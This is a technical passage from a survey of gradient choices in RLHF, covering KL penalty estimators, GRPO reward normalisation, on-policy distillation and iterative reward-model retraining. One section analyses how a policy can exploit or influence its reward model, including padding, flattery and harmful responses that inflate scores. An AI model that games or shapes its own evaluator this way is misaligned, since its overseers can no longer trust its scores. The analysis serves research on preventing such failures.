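With $k_1$ in the loss, training should behave on average as if there were no penalty, but the penalty still adds $\beta$ times a random score to every update. Llama's training became unstable at three of the four values of $\beta$, and Shah and colleagues suggest that this noise is the reason.

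They attribute the collapse with $k_3$ in the reward to high bias and variance. The two-outcome example suggests a more specific cause, that the penalty's gradient has the wrong sign. The gradient in that example is $1.386-1.875=-0.489$, so the penalty pushes the policy further from the reference. With an even reference and two outcomes, the sign is wrong at every value of $p$ except 0.5.

Adding the same estimate to both the reward and the loss supplies both terms of the product rule, so either $k_1$ or $k_3$ gives the full gradient. Shah and colleagues tried this on Qwen2.5-7B with $\beta=0.1$. All three settings with a correct gradient did better than $k_3$ in the loss alone. Putting $k_1$ in the reward gave the best scores on mathematics, and putting $k_3$ in both places gave the best scores on science questions outside the training domain.

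In the main comparison at $\beta=0.05$, putting $k_1$ in the reward instead of $k_3$ in the loss improved Qwen's scores by an average of 6% on mathematics and 19% on college science questions, relative to the lower score. For Llama, the improvements were 16% and 4%. It is unclear how much of this comes from the correct gradient, because the two penalties don't restrain the policy equally at the same $\beta$. In the earlier table, the swapped penalty with $\beta=0.1$ keeps the policy much closer to the reference than the correct penalty does. Shah and colleagues found that smaller values of $\beta$ gave higher scores with either method, so the correct penalty may have done better partly because it was weaker. In a test on code reasoning, training without any KL penalty did best.

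Tang and Munos avoided this problem by plotting reward against the KL divergence reached. They trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model on MATH and found that $k_3$ in the loss and the correct token-level gradient gave similar curves. Differentiating $k_1$ was the least efficient because it needed a higher divergence to reach the same reward. They suggest that the curves were similar because the policy stayed so close to the reference that the two directions of the divergence hardly differed, and that longer training could make them differ more.

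The choice of penalty also affected stability when Shah and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on an arithmetic puzzle with highly asynchronous generation. The samples in that setting come from older versions of the model, and none of the four penalties has an exact gradient. Training was stable with $k_1$ in the reward or $k_3$ in the loss, and unstable with the other two or with no penalty.

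### When the trainer rescales the reward

The advice to put $k_1$ in the reward assumes that the trainer doesn't rescale rewards afterwards. The original GRPO divides each response's advantage by the standard deviation of the rewards in its group. Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Future-KL Regularized GRPO*, show what this does when rewards are 0 or 1. If $p$ is now the probability that the policy answers a prompt correctly, the average gradient is

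$$\frac{\nabla_\theta p}{\sqrt{p(1-p)}}=\nabla_\theta\big(2\arcsin\sqrt p\big),$$

so GRPO increases $2\arcsin\sqrt p$ rather than $p$. A KL penalty placed in the reward before the division changes the standard deviation and gets rescaled along with everything else. Consider a group in which every response is correct. Without a penalty, all the advantages are zero. With one, the only differences within the group come from the log-ratios, and dividing by their standard deviation cancels $\beta$. The penalty then has full strength no matter how small $\beta$ is.

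Yao and colleagues report that GRPO with the KL penalty in the reward collapsed at all three model sizes they trained. Shah and colleagues found training stable with the penalty in the reward, but their on-policy runs used a leave-one-out baseline, which subtracts the average reward of the other responses and doesn't divide by the standard deviation.

Yao and colleagues propose computing the normalised advantage from the original rewards and only then subtracting $\beta\sum_{j\ge t}\ell_j$ from it at each token. This adds the full KL gradient, including the terms from later tokens, without changing the normalisation. They prove a more general version for any penalty summed over tokens. The method, called FRPO, needs only one extra running sum. The table gives their results on mathematics as the percentage of problems solved at least once in 16 attempts.

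| Model | Penalty | MATH500 | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | None | 78.6 | 25.8 | 16.8 |
| | KL in the loss | 77.1 | 27.2 | 18.3 |
| | FRPO | 85.3 | 27.0 | 20.3 |
| Qwen3-4B | None | 86.2 | 29.4 | 34.2 |
| | KL in the loss | 91.1 | 46.5 | 50.9 |
| | FRPO | 92.9 | 41.1 | 42.2 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | None | 91.6 | 53.1 | 27.5 |
| | KL in the loss | 90.2 | 51.3 | 22.0 |
| | FRPO | 96.1 | 63.9 | 45.2 |

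FRPO scored clearly higher than KL in the loss at the largest size, but lower on both AIME competitions at 4 billion parameters. With KL in the loss, the 4-billion-parameter model also scored more than twice as high on AIME 2025 as the 30-billion-parameter model. A smaller model outscoring a larger one by this much suggests that scores vary a lot between training runs. The reported standard deviations don't measure that variation, because they come from resampling the answers, not from repeating the training.

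### On-policy distillation

The missing later penalties should matter most when the policy starts far from the reference and the KL divergence is the whole objective. This is the case in *on-policy distillation*, in which a student model writes responses and a teacher model grades every token. The objective is $\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{student}}\|\pi_{\text{teacher}})$. Thinking Machines Lab's *On-Policy Distillation* notes that a program for reinforcement learning with a KL penalty can be adapted by changing one line to replace the reference model with the teacher.

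Tang and Munos distilled a 70-billion-parameter Llama model into an 8-billion-parameter one on the MATH prompts and measured the KL divergence over whole responses. Differentiating $k_3$ at each token did little to reduce this divergence. The correct token-level gradient reduced it, and the full gradient reduced it faster. The cumulative estimate and a version of the full gradient with a leave-one-out baseline reduced it fastest. This is the clearest evidence that both errors can matter in a language model. However, the test measured the same divergence that the full gradient minimises, so it doesn't establish that the student was better at mathematics.

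Current distillation methods mostly use token-level gradients. *Distilling the Shape of Uncertainty* (2026) distinguishes three versions. The first computes each token-level divergence over the full vocabulary, the second uses only the student's $k$ most likely tokens, and the third uses only the sampled token, with the negative log-ratio $-\ell_t$ as its advantage. *A Token-Level Analysis of Sampled-Token Reverse-KL On-Policy Distillation* (2026) instead differentiates $k_2$, which gives the same gradient as the sampled-token version on fresh samples. Using the full vocabulary removes sampling noise at the current token but still omits that token's effect on the divergence at later tokens.

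Thinking Machines Lab uses a discount factor of zero, so the update for each token includes only that token's log-ratio and leaves out its effect on later ones. Nota and Thomas found that a policy could learn the worst possible behaviour in this extreme setting. The developers acknowledge that a positive discount factor is more mathematically correct, but they saw no improvement from it. With a discount factor of zero, their 8-billion-parameter student still improved from 60% to 70% on AIME 2024 in about 150 steps. *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (2026), in which the teacher is the same model with access to feedback on its answer, also reports that the full gradient gave no measurable gain that would justify its complexity.

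These findings don't directly contradict those of Tang and Munos, who measured divergence rather than task performance. The starting point may also matter, because Thinking Machines Lab generally begins with a student that has already had supervised training on relevant material, so it is more likely to write what the teacher would. The full gradient is noisier too. If the later log-ratios are independent, the sum of 1,000 of them has about 32 times the standard deviation of one, and the useful signal from distant tokens may be small in comparison.

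Both gradients lead to the same optimum when a student can match its teacher at every state, but no student can match several teachers that disagree. *Understanding Off- vs On-Policy Distillation* (2026) derives the best student for that case. At each state, it takes a weighted geometric mean of the teachers' probabilities for a token, then multiplies the result by a value that measures how well the teachers agree on the possible continuations. For example, suppose two equally weighted teachers both choose A or B with probability 0.5. After A they agree completely, but after B one teacher gives two words probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, while the other gives them 0.1 and 0.9. The continuation values are 1 for A and 0.6 for B, so the best student chooses A with probability $1/(1+0.6)=0.625$. A student trained with token-level gradients would choose A half the time, because the teachers' later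 disagreement doesn't affect its first token.

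## What changes when the reward model is retrained on the policy's own outputs?

The policy gradient theorem gives the whole derivative of expected reward only if the rewards don't depend on $\theta$, but in *iterative RLHF* they do. After updating the policy, developers have people or another language model compare its new responses, retrain the reward model on those comparisons, and update the policy again. They do this to keep the reward model accurate, since it is most reliable on text like its training data and the policy soon produces other kinds of text.

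From the second round onwards, the score of any response depends on $\theta$, because the reward model was trained on responses the policy generated. Each policy update still treats the reward model as fixed, so even an exact policy gradient on fresh samples is only part of the total derivative. Gauthier, Bach and Jordan (2026) derive the other part in *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF*.

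### The chain rule through the reward model

Let $\phi$ be the reward model's parameters and $r_\phi(x,y)$ its score for a response. The algebra is shorter if people rate single responses, so suppose that each response has a true rating $U(x,y)$ and that retraining minimises the average squared error on the policy's responses:

$$\mathcal L(\theta,\phi)=\mathbb E_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\big[\ell(x,y;\phi)\big],\qquad \ell=\tfrac12\big(r_\phi(x,y)-U(x,y)\big)^2.$$

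Write $\phi^*(\theta)$ for the parameters that minimise this loss, and $\mathcal J(\theta,\phi)$ for the policy's average score under $r_\phi$. (A KL penalty doesn't contain $\phi$, so it adds nothing new here.) Once we count the retraining, the policy's objective is $F(\theta)=\mathcal J(\theta,\phi^*(\theta))$, and the chain rule gives

$$\nabla_\theta F=\nabla_\theta\mathcal J+\Big(\frac{d\phi^*}{d\theta}\Big)^{\!\top}\nabla_\phi\mathcal J.$$

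The first term is the usual policy gradient. The second requires the derivative of $\phi^*$, which is the output of a training run and has no formula. Implicit differentiation gets around this. At the minimum, $\nabla_\phi\mathcal L(\theta,\phi^*(\theta))=0$ for every $\theta$, so the derivative of the left side with respect to $\theta$ is also zero:

$$H\,\frac{d\phi^*}{d\theta}+\nabla^2_{\phi\theta}\mathcal L=0,\qquad H=\nabla^2_{\phi\phi}\mathcal L.$$

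The policy's parameters enter $\mathcal L$ only through the samples, so the log-derivative identity turns $\nabla^2_{\phi\theta}\mathcal L$ into an average of $\nabla_\phi\ell$ times the score function. Solving for the derivative gives

$$\frac{d\phi^*}{d\theta}=\mathbb E_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\big[\mathcal I(x,y)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)^{\top}\big],\qquad \mathcal I(x,y)=-H^{-1}\nabla_\phi\ell(x,y;\phi^*).$$

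Statisticians call $\mathcal I$ an *influence function*. It measures how fast the trained parameters move when one training example gets slightly more weight. It appears here because when the policy produces a response more often, that response gets more weight in the next training set.

Let $\bar g=\mathbb E[\nabla_\phi r_\phi]$ be the direction in $\phi$ that raises the policy's average score fastest. Substituting everything into the chain rule leaves an ordinary policy gradient with a different reward:

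$$\nabla_\theta F=\mathbb E_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\big[\tilde r(x,y)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\big],\qquad \tilde r=r_{\phi^*}+\langle\bar g,\mathcal I(x,y)\rangle.$$

Gauthier and colleagues call $\tilde r$ the implicit effective reward. Its second part, the influence term, measures how much extra training on this response would raise the average score of the policy's responses. They derive the same structure for pairwise comparisons, where the reward model's error is the gap between its predicted probability that one response beats another and the true probability.

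With squared error, the influence term is $-(r_{\phi^*}-U)\,\bar g^{\top}H^{-1}\nabla_\phi r_{\phi^*}$, which is zero for any response that the reward model scores correctly. If the model can fit every rating, retraining returns the same scores whatever mixture of responses the policy writes, and the usual gradient equals the total derivative. The term matters when the reward model cannot fit every rating, because the policy's sampling frequencies then determine which responses it scores accurately.

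### A reward model that measures only length

Suppose a reward model can learn only one number, the value of length, so that $r=\phi f$, where $f$ is the length of the response. Response A is short and good, with $f=1$ and a true rating of 1. Response B is padded, with $f=2$ and a true rating of 0.2. If the policy writes A with probability $p$, least squares gives

$$\phi^*=\frac{\mathbb E[fU]}{\mathbb E[f^2]}=\frac{0.4+0.6p}{4-3p}.$$

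At $p=0.5$ this is 0.28.

| | True rating | Score | Influence term | Effective reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Response A | 1 | 0.28 | +0.432 | 0.712 |
| Response B | 0.2 | 0.56 | −0.432 | 0.128 |
| A minus B | 0.8 | **−0.28** | 0.864 | **0.584** |

The last row contains derivatives with respect to $p$. The usual gradient is −0.28, so training makes the padded response, B, more common. Retraining then lowers $\phi$, and both scores fall, but B's score is still twice A's. The policy ends up always writing B, and the average true rating drops from 0.6 to 0.2. Gauthier and colleagues use the term *alignment collapse* for this kind of failure, in which the policy exploits an error in the reward model and retraining on the resulting data doesn't remove it. The total derivative is positive at every $p$ in this example, so following it leads to A.

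### A stable policy need not be a good one

*Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) studies the general case in which deploying a model changes the data it will be judged on, as a traffic forecast changes which roads drivers take. A model is *performatively stable* if no other model does better on the data that its own deployment produces, and *performatively optimal* if it does best when each model is judged on the data that it would itself produce. Retraining therefore gives no reason to change a stable model, even though that model may not be optimal.

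In iterative RLHF, a policy in the interior of the parameter space is stable when the usual gradient is zero at the retrained reward model, while an optimum requires the total derivative to be zero. In the length example, always writing B is stable because the reward model learns $\phi=0.1$ and scores A at 0.1 and B at 0.2, so the next update leaves the policy unchanged. Always writing A is optimal but unstable. The reward model then learns $\phi=1$, which scores A correctly but B at 2, so the next update moves the policy towards B.

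Perdomo and colleagues proved that repeated retraining converges to a single stable point if the loss is smooth and strongly convex (it curves upwards in every direction and so has one minimum) and the data change little enough when the model changes. Under these conditions, stable and optimal points also lie close together. In the length example the data change too much, because any positive $\phi$ makes B the best choice.

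Gauthier and colleagues prove a similar result for a linear reward model whose policy makes the best response at every round. The policy's action is a vector that always points in the direction of the reward model's initial weights, because the reward model is never trained on data from any other direction. The action also settles beyond the best point along that line. The policy may therefore be bad even when both models have stopped changing.

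### Which model moves first?

The objective $F$ describes a *Stackelberg game*, in which one player commits first and the other responds. The policy is the first player, and the reward model is then fitted to the policy's data. Optimisation researchers call such problems bilevel because one optimisation is nested inside another.

*PARL* (Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues, 2023) reverses the order. It sets the reward model first, then trains the policy to maximise the reward. The outer objective is how well the reward model predicts human comparisons between that policy's responses. Changing the reward changes the policy, which changes the data in the objective. *PARL* computes this effect by the same kind of implicit differentiation, which requires the inverse of the policy objective's Hessian (its matrix of second derivatives). The paper reports needing up to 63% fewer samples than earlier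 methods in simulated robot control.

An inverse Hessian is out of reach for a policy with billions of parameters. Ding, Chakraborty and colleagues (2024), in *SAIL*, keep the order but remove the inner problem. For a reward with a KL penalty, the best policy $\pi$ determines the reward up to a constant for each prompt:

$$r(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}+\beta\log Z(x).$$

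The constant cancels when two responses are compared, so one set of parameters, $\theta$, can describe both the policy and the reward. The objective becomes the average of $\log\sigma(m_\theta)$, where $\sigma$ is the sigmoid function and $m_\theta$ is the reward of the preferred response minus that of the other. Because the policy writes both responses, $\theta$ affects the samples as well as the function being averaged, and the product rule gives the gradient two terms. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a policy on comparisons without a separate reward model, uses the direct term, which comes from differentiating the function with the samples held fixed. SAIL adds the sampling term, which accounts for how $\theta$ changes the distribution of the samples.

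The sampling term favours pairs that are easy to rank, regardless of how good the responses are. The quantity $\log\sigma(m_\theta)$ is never positive and is closest to zero for pairs whose winner the model predicts with confidence, so the term makes both members of such pairs more probable. For example, an excellent answer paired with an obviously bad one is easy to rank, so the bad answer becomes more probable too. PARL's objective has the same property, because training can improve the reward model's predictions by selecting a reward whose policy writes easily ranked responses.

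Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) also point out in *On the Convergence of Self-Improving Online LLM Alignment* that SAIL's objective isn't guaranteed to be strongly concave, so the usual convergence proofs don't apply. They add a reverse KL penalty and prove that, within a bounded set of parameters, gradient ascent on the new objective converges to a global optimum.

*AI Alignment through a Game-theoretic Lens* (2026) describes STA-RLHF (Makar-Limanov and colleagues, 2024) as a method with the language model as leader and the reward model as follower. Gauthier and colleagues use the same order, but they note that STA-RLHF relies on nested gradient steps and doesn't derive the influence term.

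| Method | First mover | What it adds to the usual gradient |
|---|---|---|
| PARL | Reward model | Effect of the reward on the policy, and so on the comparison data |
| SAIL | Reward model, merged with the policy | Effect of the policy on which pairs it compares |
| STA-RLHF | Policy | Nested gradient steps, without an explicit formula |
| Gauthier and colleagues | Policy | Effect of the policy on the retrained reward model |

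The order of the two optimizations determines the objective. PARL optimizes a reward model to predict comparisons well on responses from the policy trained on it, while Gauthier and colleagues optimize a policy to score highly under the reward model retrained on its outputs. Neither objective is the true rating of the responses, so completing its gradient helps only as far as the objective tracks that rating.

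### Reweighting the reward model's data

Another approach leaves the policy's gradient alone and changes only the reward model's training. Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, start from a standard set-up in which the reward model has only seen pairs of responses from the original policy $\pi_1$. With unlimited data, its training converges to the best reward model for $\pi_1$'s responses. That isn't generally the best one for the current policy, unless the reward model can represent human preferences exactly. They therefore multiply each pair's loss by an importance weight:

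$$w(x,y_w,y_l)=\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)\,\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_1(y_w\mid x)\,\pi_1(y_l\mid x)},$$

where $y_w$ is the preferred response and $y_l$ the other one. This estimates $\phi^*(\theta)$ without new responses or new labels. The policy update then treats the result as fixed, so the influence term is still missing.

The weight is a product of two sequence-level ratios, so it has a worse version of the variance problem described earlier. Ackermann and colleagues' error bound grows in proportion to the largest weight. In their language-model experiments, they limit the weights by raising them to the power 0.001 and by taking the ratio against a mixture with 10% of the current policy. A ratio against this mixture can't exceed 10, so raising it to that power gives at most about 1.002. A pair that the current policy is $e^{100}$ times less likely to write keeps about 90% of its weight,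 so in practice the correction only slightly reduces the weight of pairs that the policy would almost never write now.

The experiments used a large reward model in place of human judges and measured how often it preferred the policy's response to a reference response. On summarisation with the 1-billion-parameter Pythia model, the win rate over three seeds was 62.9% for PPO and 73.6% after two rounds of reweighted retraining. With a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 model, it rose from 80.5% to 89.6% on summarisation and from 66.1% to 69.5% on a chatbot task. Each Qwen result came from a single run. Every new stage also reset the KL penalty's reference to the latest policy, which lets the policy move further from its starting point. Because the weights were nearly equal, that change could account for much of the gain.

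### Foresighted policy optimisation

Gauthier and colleagues turn their formula into a training method, foresighted policy optimisation (FPO), which adds $\gamma$ times the influence term to the reward. Computing the term exactly would require the inverse Hessian of the reward model's loss, so they make three approximations. They replace the Hessian with the identity matrix, use the current reward model instead of the fully retrained one, and replace the average gradient $\bar g$ with the gradient of the response's own score. With squared error, what remains is

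$$-\big(r_\phi(x,y)-U(x,y)\big)\,\|\nabla_\phi r_\phi(x,y)\|^2.$$

Adding this *relaxed* correction to $r_\phi$ moves the score towards the true rating $U$, lowering the reward of overrated responses and raising that of underrated ones. If $\gamma\|\nabla_\phi r_\phi\|^2=1$, the corrected score is exactly $U$. The correction also requires $U$ itself.

The *lookahead* correction avoids using $U$. Training the reward model for one step on an overrated response lowers that response's score, so the change in score between two successive versions of the reward model estimates the error. Gauthier and colleagues also apply this estimate to newly generated responses, although the derivation no longer strictly holds for them.

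In their first test, which involves no language, the policy chooses a point in ten dimensions, and the true rating peaks sharply around one target point. The reward model is a small neural network with two hidden layers of 32 units, retrained over 4,000 rounds on the 50 most recent samples. With the standard method, the policy first approaches the target and then drifts away. With the relaxed correction, it ends close to the target, and this result holds over five random seeds.

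Two simpler changes also helped the standard method. Widening the hidden layers from 32 to 256 units largely eliminated the collapse, as one would expect if the influence term arises because the reward model can't fit the ratings. Keeping all past samples instead of the latest 50 also let the policy approach the target, though a buffer of 500 didn't work reliably. A developer might try both changes before adding a correction.

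The derivation assumes that the reward model's loss is strongly convex, but in this test it wasn't. Gauthier and colleagues computed the Hessian at 81 points during training and found a negative eigenvalue every time, so the loss always curved downwards in some direction. They also compared the correction's gradient with and without the inverse Hessian and found an average cosine similarity of 0.956, which supports replacing the Hessian with the identity matrix in this small network. The test is weaker evidence for replacing $\bar g$ with the response's own gradient, because the policy's samples here lie so close together that the two are nearly the same, while a language model's responses vary far more.

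The second test uses Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct as the policy. In each of 500 rounds, the policy writes eight candidate answers of up to 32 tokens to one prompt. The standard method selects the candidate with the highest score, and FPO adds its correction before selecting. The trainer then fine-tunes the policy on the selected answer and updates only the last layer of the reward model. A frozen copy of the original Llama model supplies the "true" preferences, with ratings based on the average log-probability it assigns to the tokens in each response.

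After training, each policy answered the 817 questions in TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common misconceptions. Another model, Qwen3.5-9B, compared the answers without labels showing which policy produced them.

| Comparison | Wins | Losses | Ties | Win rate without ties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relaxed FPO against standard | 440 | 256 | 121 | 63.22% |
| Lookahead FPO against standard | 242 | 201 | 374 | 54.63% |
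| Relaxed FPO against lookahead FPO | 446 | 232 | 139 | 65.78% |

The relaxed correction clearly outperformed the standard method, but it queried the preference oracle about every candidate, while the standard method learned from the oracle only through the reward model. The experiment has no fair baseline, which would give the standard method the same access, for example by mixing the oracle's rating into the score. The relaxed policy also sometimes declined to give any information, and the judge's instructions penalised confident falsehoods, so caution may explain part of the difference.

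The lookahead correction is the better test because it uses no extra information when selecting. Its estimate of the reward model's error had the right sign for about 93% of candidates, and it changed the selected answer in 45% of rounds. But its advantage is small, with a win rate of 52.5% when each tie counts as half a win. The reported p-value of 0.029 comes from a one-sided test, and a two-sided test would give about 0.057. Both tests account only for variation between questions. Each method was trained only once, with one seed, so another run might reverse a gap of this size.

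### Should a policy be rewarded for influencing its evaluator?

Even if one could compute the influence term exactly, there is a reason to leave it out. A reward model is supposed to measure how good the responses are. The effective reward gives the policy an incentive to change that measurement, so the policy may learn to raise its scores without improving its answers. Gauthier and colleagues note that a response gets a bonus if training on it pushes the reward model to overestimate that response.

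In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (2020), Krueger, Maharaj and Leike studied the incentives a learner can have to change its own data. A recommendation system, for example, can predict clicks better by learning its users' tastes, or by changing the users so that their clicks are easier to predict. A learner that treats its data as given may never discover the second strategy. They found that it can discover this strategy when an outer loop of meta-learning adjusts it according to its later performance. A gradient that ignores the learner's effect on its own data can therefore be seen as a safeguard.

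Farquhar, Carey and Everitt make the idea precise in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (2022). The designer chooses parts of the world that the agent should not use as a means, and trains it only on the effects of its actions that don't pass through them. In iterative RLHF, $\theta$ affects the score along two paths, through the response and through the reward model's parameters. Detaching the reward model blocks the second path, so the usual policy gradient is already a path-specific gradient. It removes the incentive to influence the reward model but not the influence itself. In the length example, the policy corrupted the reward model even though it was not rewarded for doing so.

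The natural reply is that influence is harmless here because retraining moves the reward model towards true preferences. A policy can't gain by being overrated if the next round of training corrects the error, and Gauthier and colleagues call an optimal policy self-correcting for this reason. The reply is exactly right if the reward model trains on true ratings with squared error and adds a learned constant to every score. At the minimum, the derivative of the loss with respect to this constant is zero, which means $\mathbb E[r_\phi-U]=0$. The average score then equals the average true rating for every policy, so $F$ is the true expected rating and the total derivative is its gradient, however crude the reward model is otherwise.

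Without that guarantee, the reply can fail badly. Suppose the reward model again learns one number, $\phi$, and assigns reward $r=\phi f$, where $f$ is now 1 for a polite response and −1 for a rude one. Response A is polite and has a true rating of 1, while response B is rude and harmful and has a true rating of −9. If the policy writes A with probability $p$, the retrained model has $\phi^*=9-8p$ and the policy's average score is $(2p-1)(9-8p)$. The table shows the rewards when the policy almost always writes A.

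| | True rating | Score | Exact influence term | Effective reward | Relaxed correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Response A | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Response B | −9 | −1 | +8 | 7 | −8 |

The usual gradient always favours A and leads to the best policy. The total derivative favours B, because training on a few harmful responses makes the reward model score politeness much more highly, which raises the score of every polite response. The policy that maximises $F$ writes the harmful response about 19% of the time. Its average score is 1.56 instead of 1, but its average true rating is −0.875, even though the reward model was trained only on correct ratings.

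Adding a constant to this reward model's scores would solve the problem, but pairwise comparisons can't determine the constant, because adding the same number to every score changes no comparison. Suppose response A beats a neutral reference response ($f=0$) 55% of the time, and response B always loses to it. A policy that always writes A then gets an average score of 0.20, while one that writes B a fifth of the time gets 0.35.

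The relaxed correction has the opposite sign for response B, and with $\gamma=1$ it restores the true ratings exactly. It counts only the effect of training on the response's own score, so it gives no reward for raising the scores of other responses. This makes it safer than the exact term, but also means it no longer estimates the total derivative. The language-model results therefore support penalising overrated responses, but they don't show that a policy would behave well if it followed the gradient of $F$.

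All of this assumes that the ratings are right. If people overrate flattering answers, a well-calibrated reward model reproduces their inflated average rating, and following the total derivative pushes the policy toward flattery as it would toward anything else rated highly. If talking to the model changes what people approve of, $U$ also depends on $\theta$, which adds a path that $F$ doesn't contain.

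Krueger and colleagues' outer loop suggests that training can still favor policies that influence the reward model, even when the reward model is detached from the gradient. Developers often train several policies with different settings and keep the best. If they run each through several rounds of retraining and choose the one with the highest final score, they select for influence on the reward model, even though no single update rewarded it.

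## Which gradient do theoretical analyses of RLHF use, and do their results depend on it?

Writing down a gradient for RLHF requires choosing which effects of $\theta$ to include. Some published results hold for both the total derivative and the surrogate gradient, others hold for only one, and a few rely on a derivative that no trainer computes.

### Following the exact gradient

In *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) study why reward models that rank responses more accurately don't always produce better policies. They model training on the KL-penalised objective $J_\beta$ as *gradient flow*, $d\theta/dt=\nabla_\theta J_\beta$, which is the limit of gradient ascent as the step size goes to zero. The reward model stays fixed and the gradient is an exact average over all possible responses, so it is the total derivative at every $\theta$.

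Their answer is reward variance, which measures how much the reward differs among the responses the policy is likely to write. Because the score averages to zero, the gradient of expected reward for one prompt is the covariance between the reward and the score. It follows that

$$\|\nabla_\theta J\|\le\sqrt{\mathrm{Var}_{\pi}(R)}\,\sqrt{\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\|\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\|^2}.$$

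If the likely responses all get nearly the same reward, the gradient is small. Razin and colleagues prove that it doesn't grow quickly later, because the higher derivatives are small too. The time needed to raise expected reward by a fixed amount is at least proportional to $V^{-1/3}$, where $V$ is the average reward variance at the start of training.

A reward model can be accurate and still have this problem. Suppose the policy writes A, B and C about equally often and almost never writes D.

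| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 1 | 0.1 | 0 | −1 |
| Accurate reward model | 1 | 0.99 | 0.98 | −1 |
| Less accurate reward model | 1 | 0 | 0.1 | −1 |

The first model ranks every pair correctly but barely separates the three likely responses, while the second puts B and C in the wrong order. If every response has its own parameter, the gradient for A's parameter is A's probability times the amount by which A's reward exceeds the average. This gradient is 0.0033 with the first model and 63 times as large, 0.211, with the second. In experiments on models with up to 8 billion parameters, Razin and colleagues also found that training on a learned reward with higher variance can produce a better policy than training on the true reward.

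The inequality above also holds for the unclipped token-level surrogate, with averages over samples from $\mu$ and each token's score multiplied by its ratio. Using older samples therefore doesn't remove the problem. Dividing by the standard deviation of the rewards, as GRPO does, changes the result. If we multiply every reward by 0.001, the variance falls by a factor of a million and the lower bound on training time rises a hundredfold, but GRPO's update stays the same except for a small constant's effect in the denominator. Razin and colleagues report that experiments with GRPO agree with their theory, but the theorem alone can't explain that agreement.

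### Freezing the rollouts and the reward

Wang, Liu and Blanchet (2026), in *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, instead work with a gradient that a trainer can estimate from a frozen rollout policy. They want a policy that does well even if the learned reward is somewhat wrong. A policy's *regret* is how far its expected reward falls short of the best policy's under the same reward function, and they minimise the worst regret over all reward functions within a distance $\delta$ of the learned one. They treat the whole response as one action. For a prompt with possible responses $y_1,\dots,y_n$, a smoothed version of the objective is

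$$F(\pi)=\sum_i\pi_i r_i-\tau\log\sum_i e^{(r_i-\delta\pi_i)/\tau},$$

where $\pi_i$ and $r_i$ are the probability and learned reward of response $i$, and $\tau$ controls the smoothing. Its exact gradient is an ordinary policy gradient with reward $r_i+\delta\sigma_i$, where the weights $\sigma_i$ are proportional to $e^{(r_i-\delta\pi_i)/\tau}$ and add up to 1. The bonus $\delta\sigma_i$ depends on $\theta$, but Wang and colleagues compute it once under the rollout policy and detach it.

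Freezing the bonus gives the exact gradient at the rollout policy, because the derivative of $F$ with respect to $\pi_i$ is already $r_i+\delta\sigma_i$. Differentiating the bonus as well would add a term that the derivative of $F$ doesn't have. But the frozen bonus becomes inaccurate once the policy moves. Suppose there are two responses with rewards 1 and 0, $\delta=4$ and $\tau=1$, and $p$ is the probability of the better one. The slope of $F$ is 2.85 at $p=0.5$, zero at the optimum, $p\approx0.69$, and −1.42 at $p=0.8$. With the bonus frozen at $p=0.5$, the slope is 2.85 everywhere, so a trainer that never refreshed the bonus would go past the optimum.

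Wang and colleagues also let $\delta$ grow with the policy's KL divergence from the reference model, because they expect the learned reward to be less reliable further from that model. A larger $\delta$ increases the worst-case regret, so differentiating through $\delta$ would add a KL penalty to the gradient. They treat $\delta$ as a constant during each update, which omits this implicit penalty, and their algorithm has no explicit one.

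Their description of the best policy for each prompt doesn't depend on any of these choices, because it concerns only the optimum. The experiments test the training procedure, and in them the method reached a peak score of 1.43 from a separate "gold" reward model, against 1.27 for GRPO and 1.20 for PPO. The trainer also clips ratios and divides by the group's standard deviation, so it doesn't follow the exact gradient of $F$ even at the rollout policy.

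### Differentiating the advantage

Some authors differentiate the advantage itself to study how training will develop. Shen, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *OmniVL-Guard*, train one model to detect forged text, images and video and to locate the altered parts. With GRPO, accuracy at detecting forgeries rose by about 36 points while accuracy at locating altered image regions fell slightly. To explain why the easy task dominates, they differentiate the surrogate gradient a second time. For response $i$ in a group of $G$, with normalised advantage $\hat A_i$, they obtain

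$$\frac{d}{d\theta}\big(W\hat A_i\big)=W'\hat A_i+W\,\frac{g'(x_i)}{G\sigma}\big[(G-1)-\hat A_i^2\big]H'(\theta).$$

Here $W$ is the part of the gradient that comes from the policy's probabilities, $x_i$ is a performance measure such as the overlap between the predicted and true regions, $g$ converts $x_i$ into a reward, and $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the group's rewards. $H$ gives $x_i$ as a smooth function of $\theta$. Its derivative $H'$ is small on hard tasks, so the paper argues that easy tasks dominate how the gradient changes.

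The difficulty is that $H'=0$ for every response, because an older policy has already written the responses and their scores are fixed. The model's *average* performance varies smoothly with $\theta$ only because $\theta$ changes which responses the model writes. That effect belongs in the sampling term, not in the derivative of a single response's reward.

The formula also leaves out the other rewards in the group. If every reward rose by the same amount, subtracting the mean would remove the increase and the normalised advantages wouldn't change, but the second term would still be nonzero. The expression is therefore wrong as a second derivative of the training objective, though it may still be a useful heuristic for choosing rewards.

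Shen, Wu and colleagues use it to justify a reward that rises more steeply as performance improves and task weights that adapt during training. Compared with supervised training, their method raised detection accuracy by 37.5 points and image localisation by 3.2. These gains are evidence for the new rewards and weights. They don't depend on whether the derivation is correct, because the new rewards and weights change the objective either way.

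### Does RLHF overlook the state distribution?

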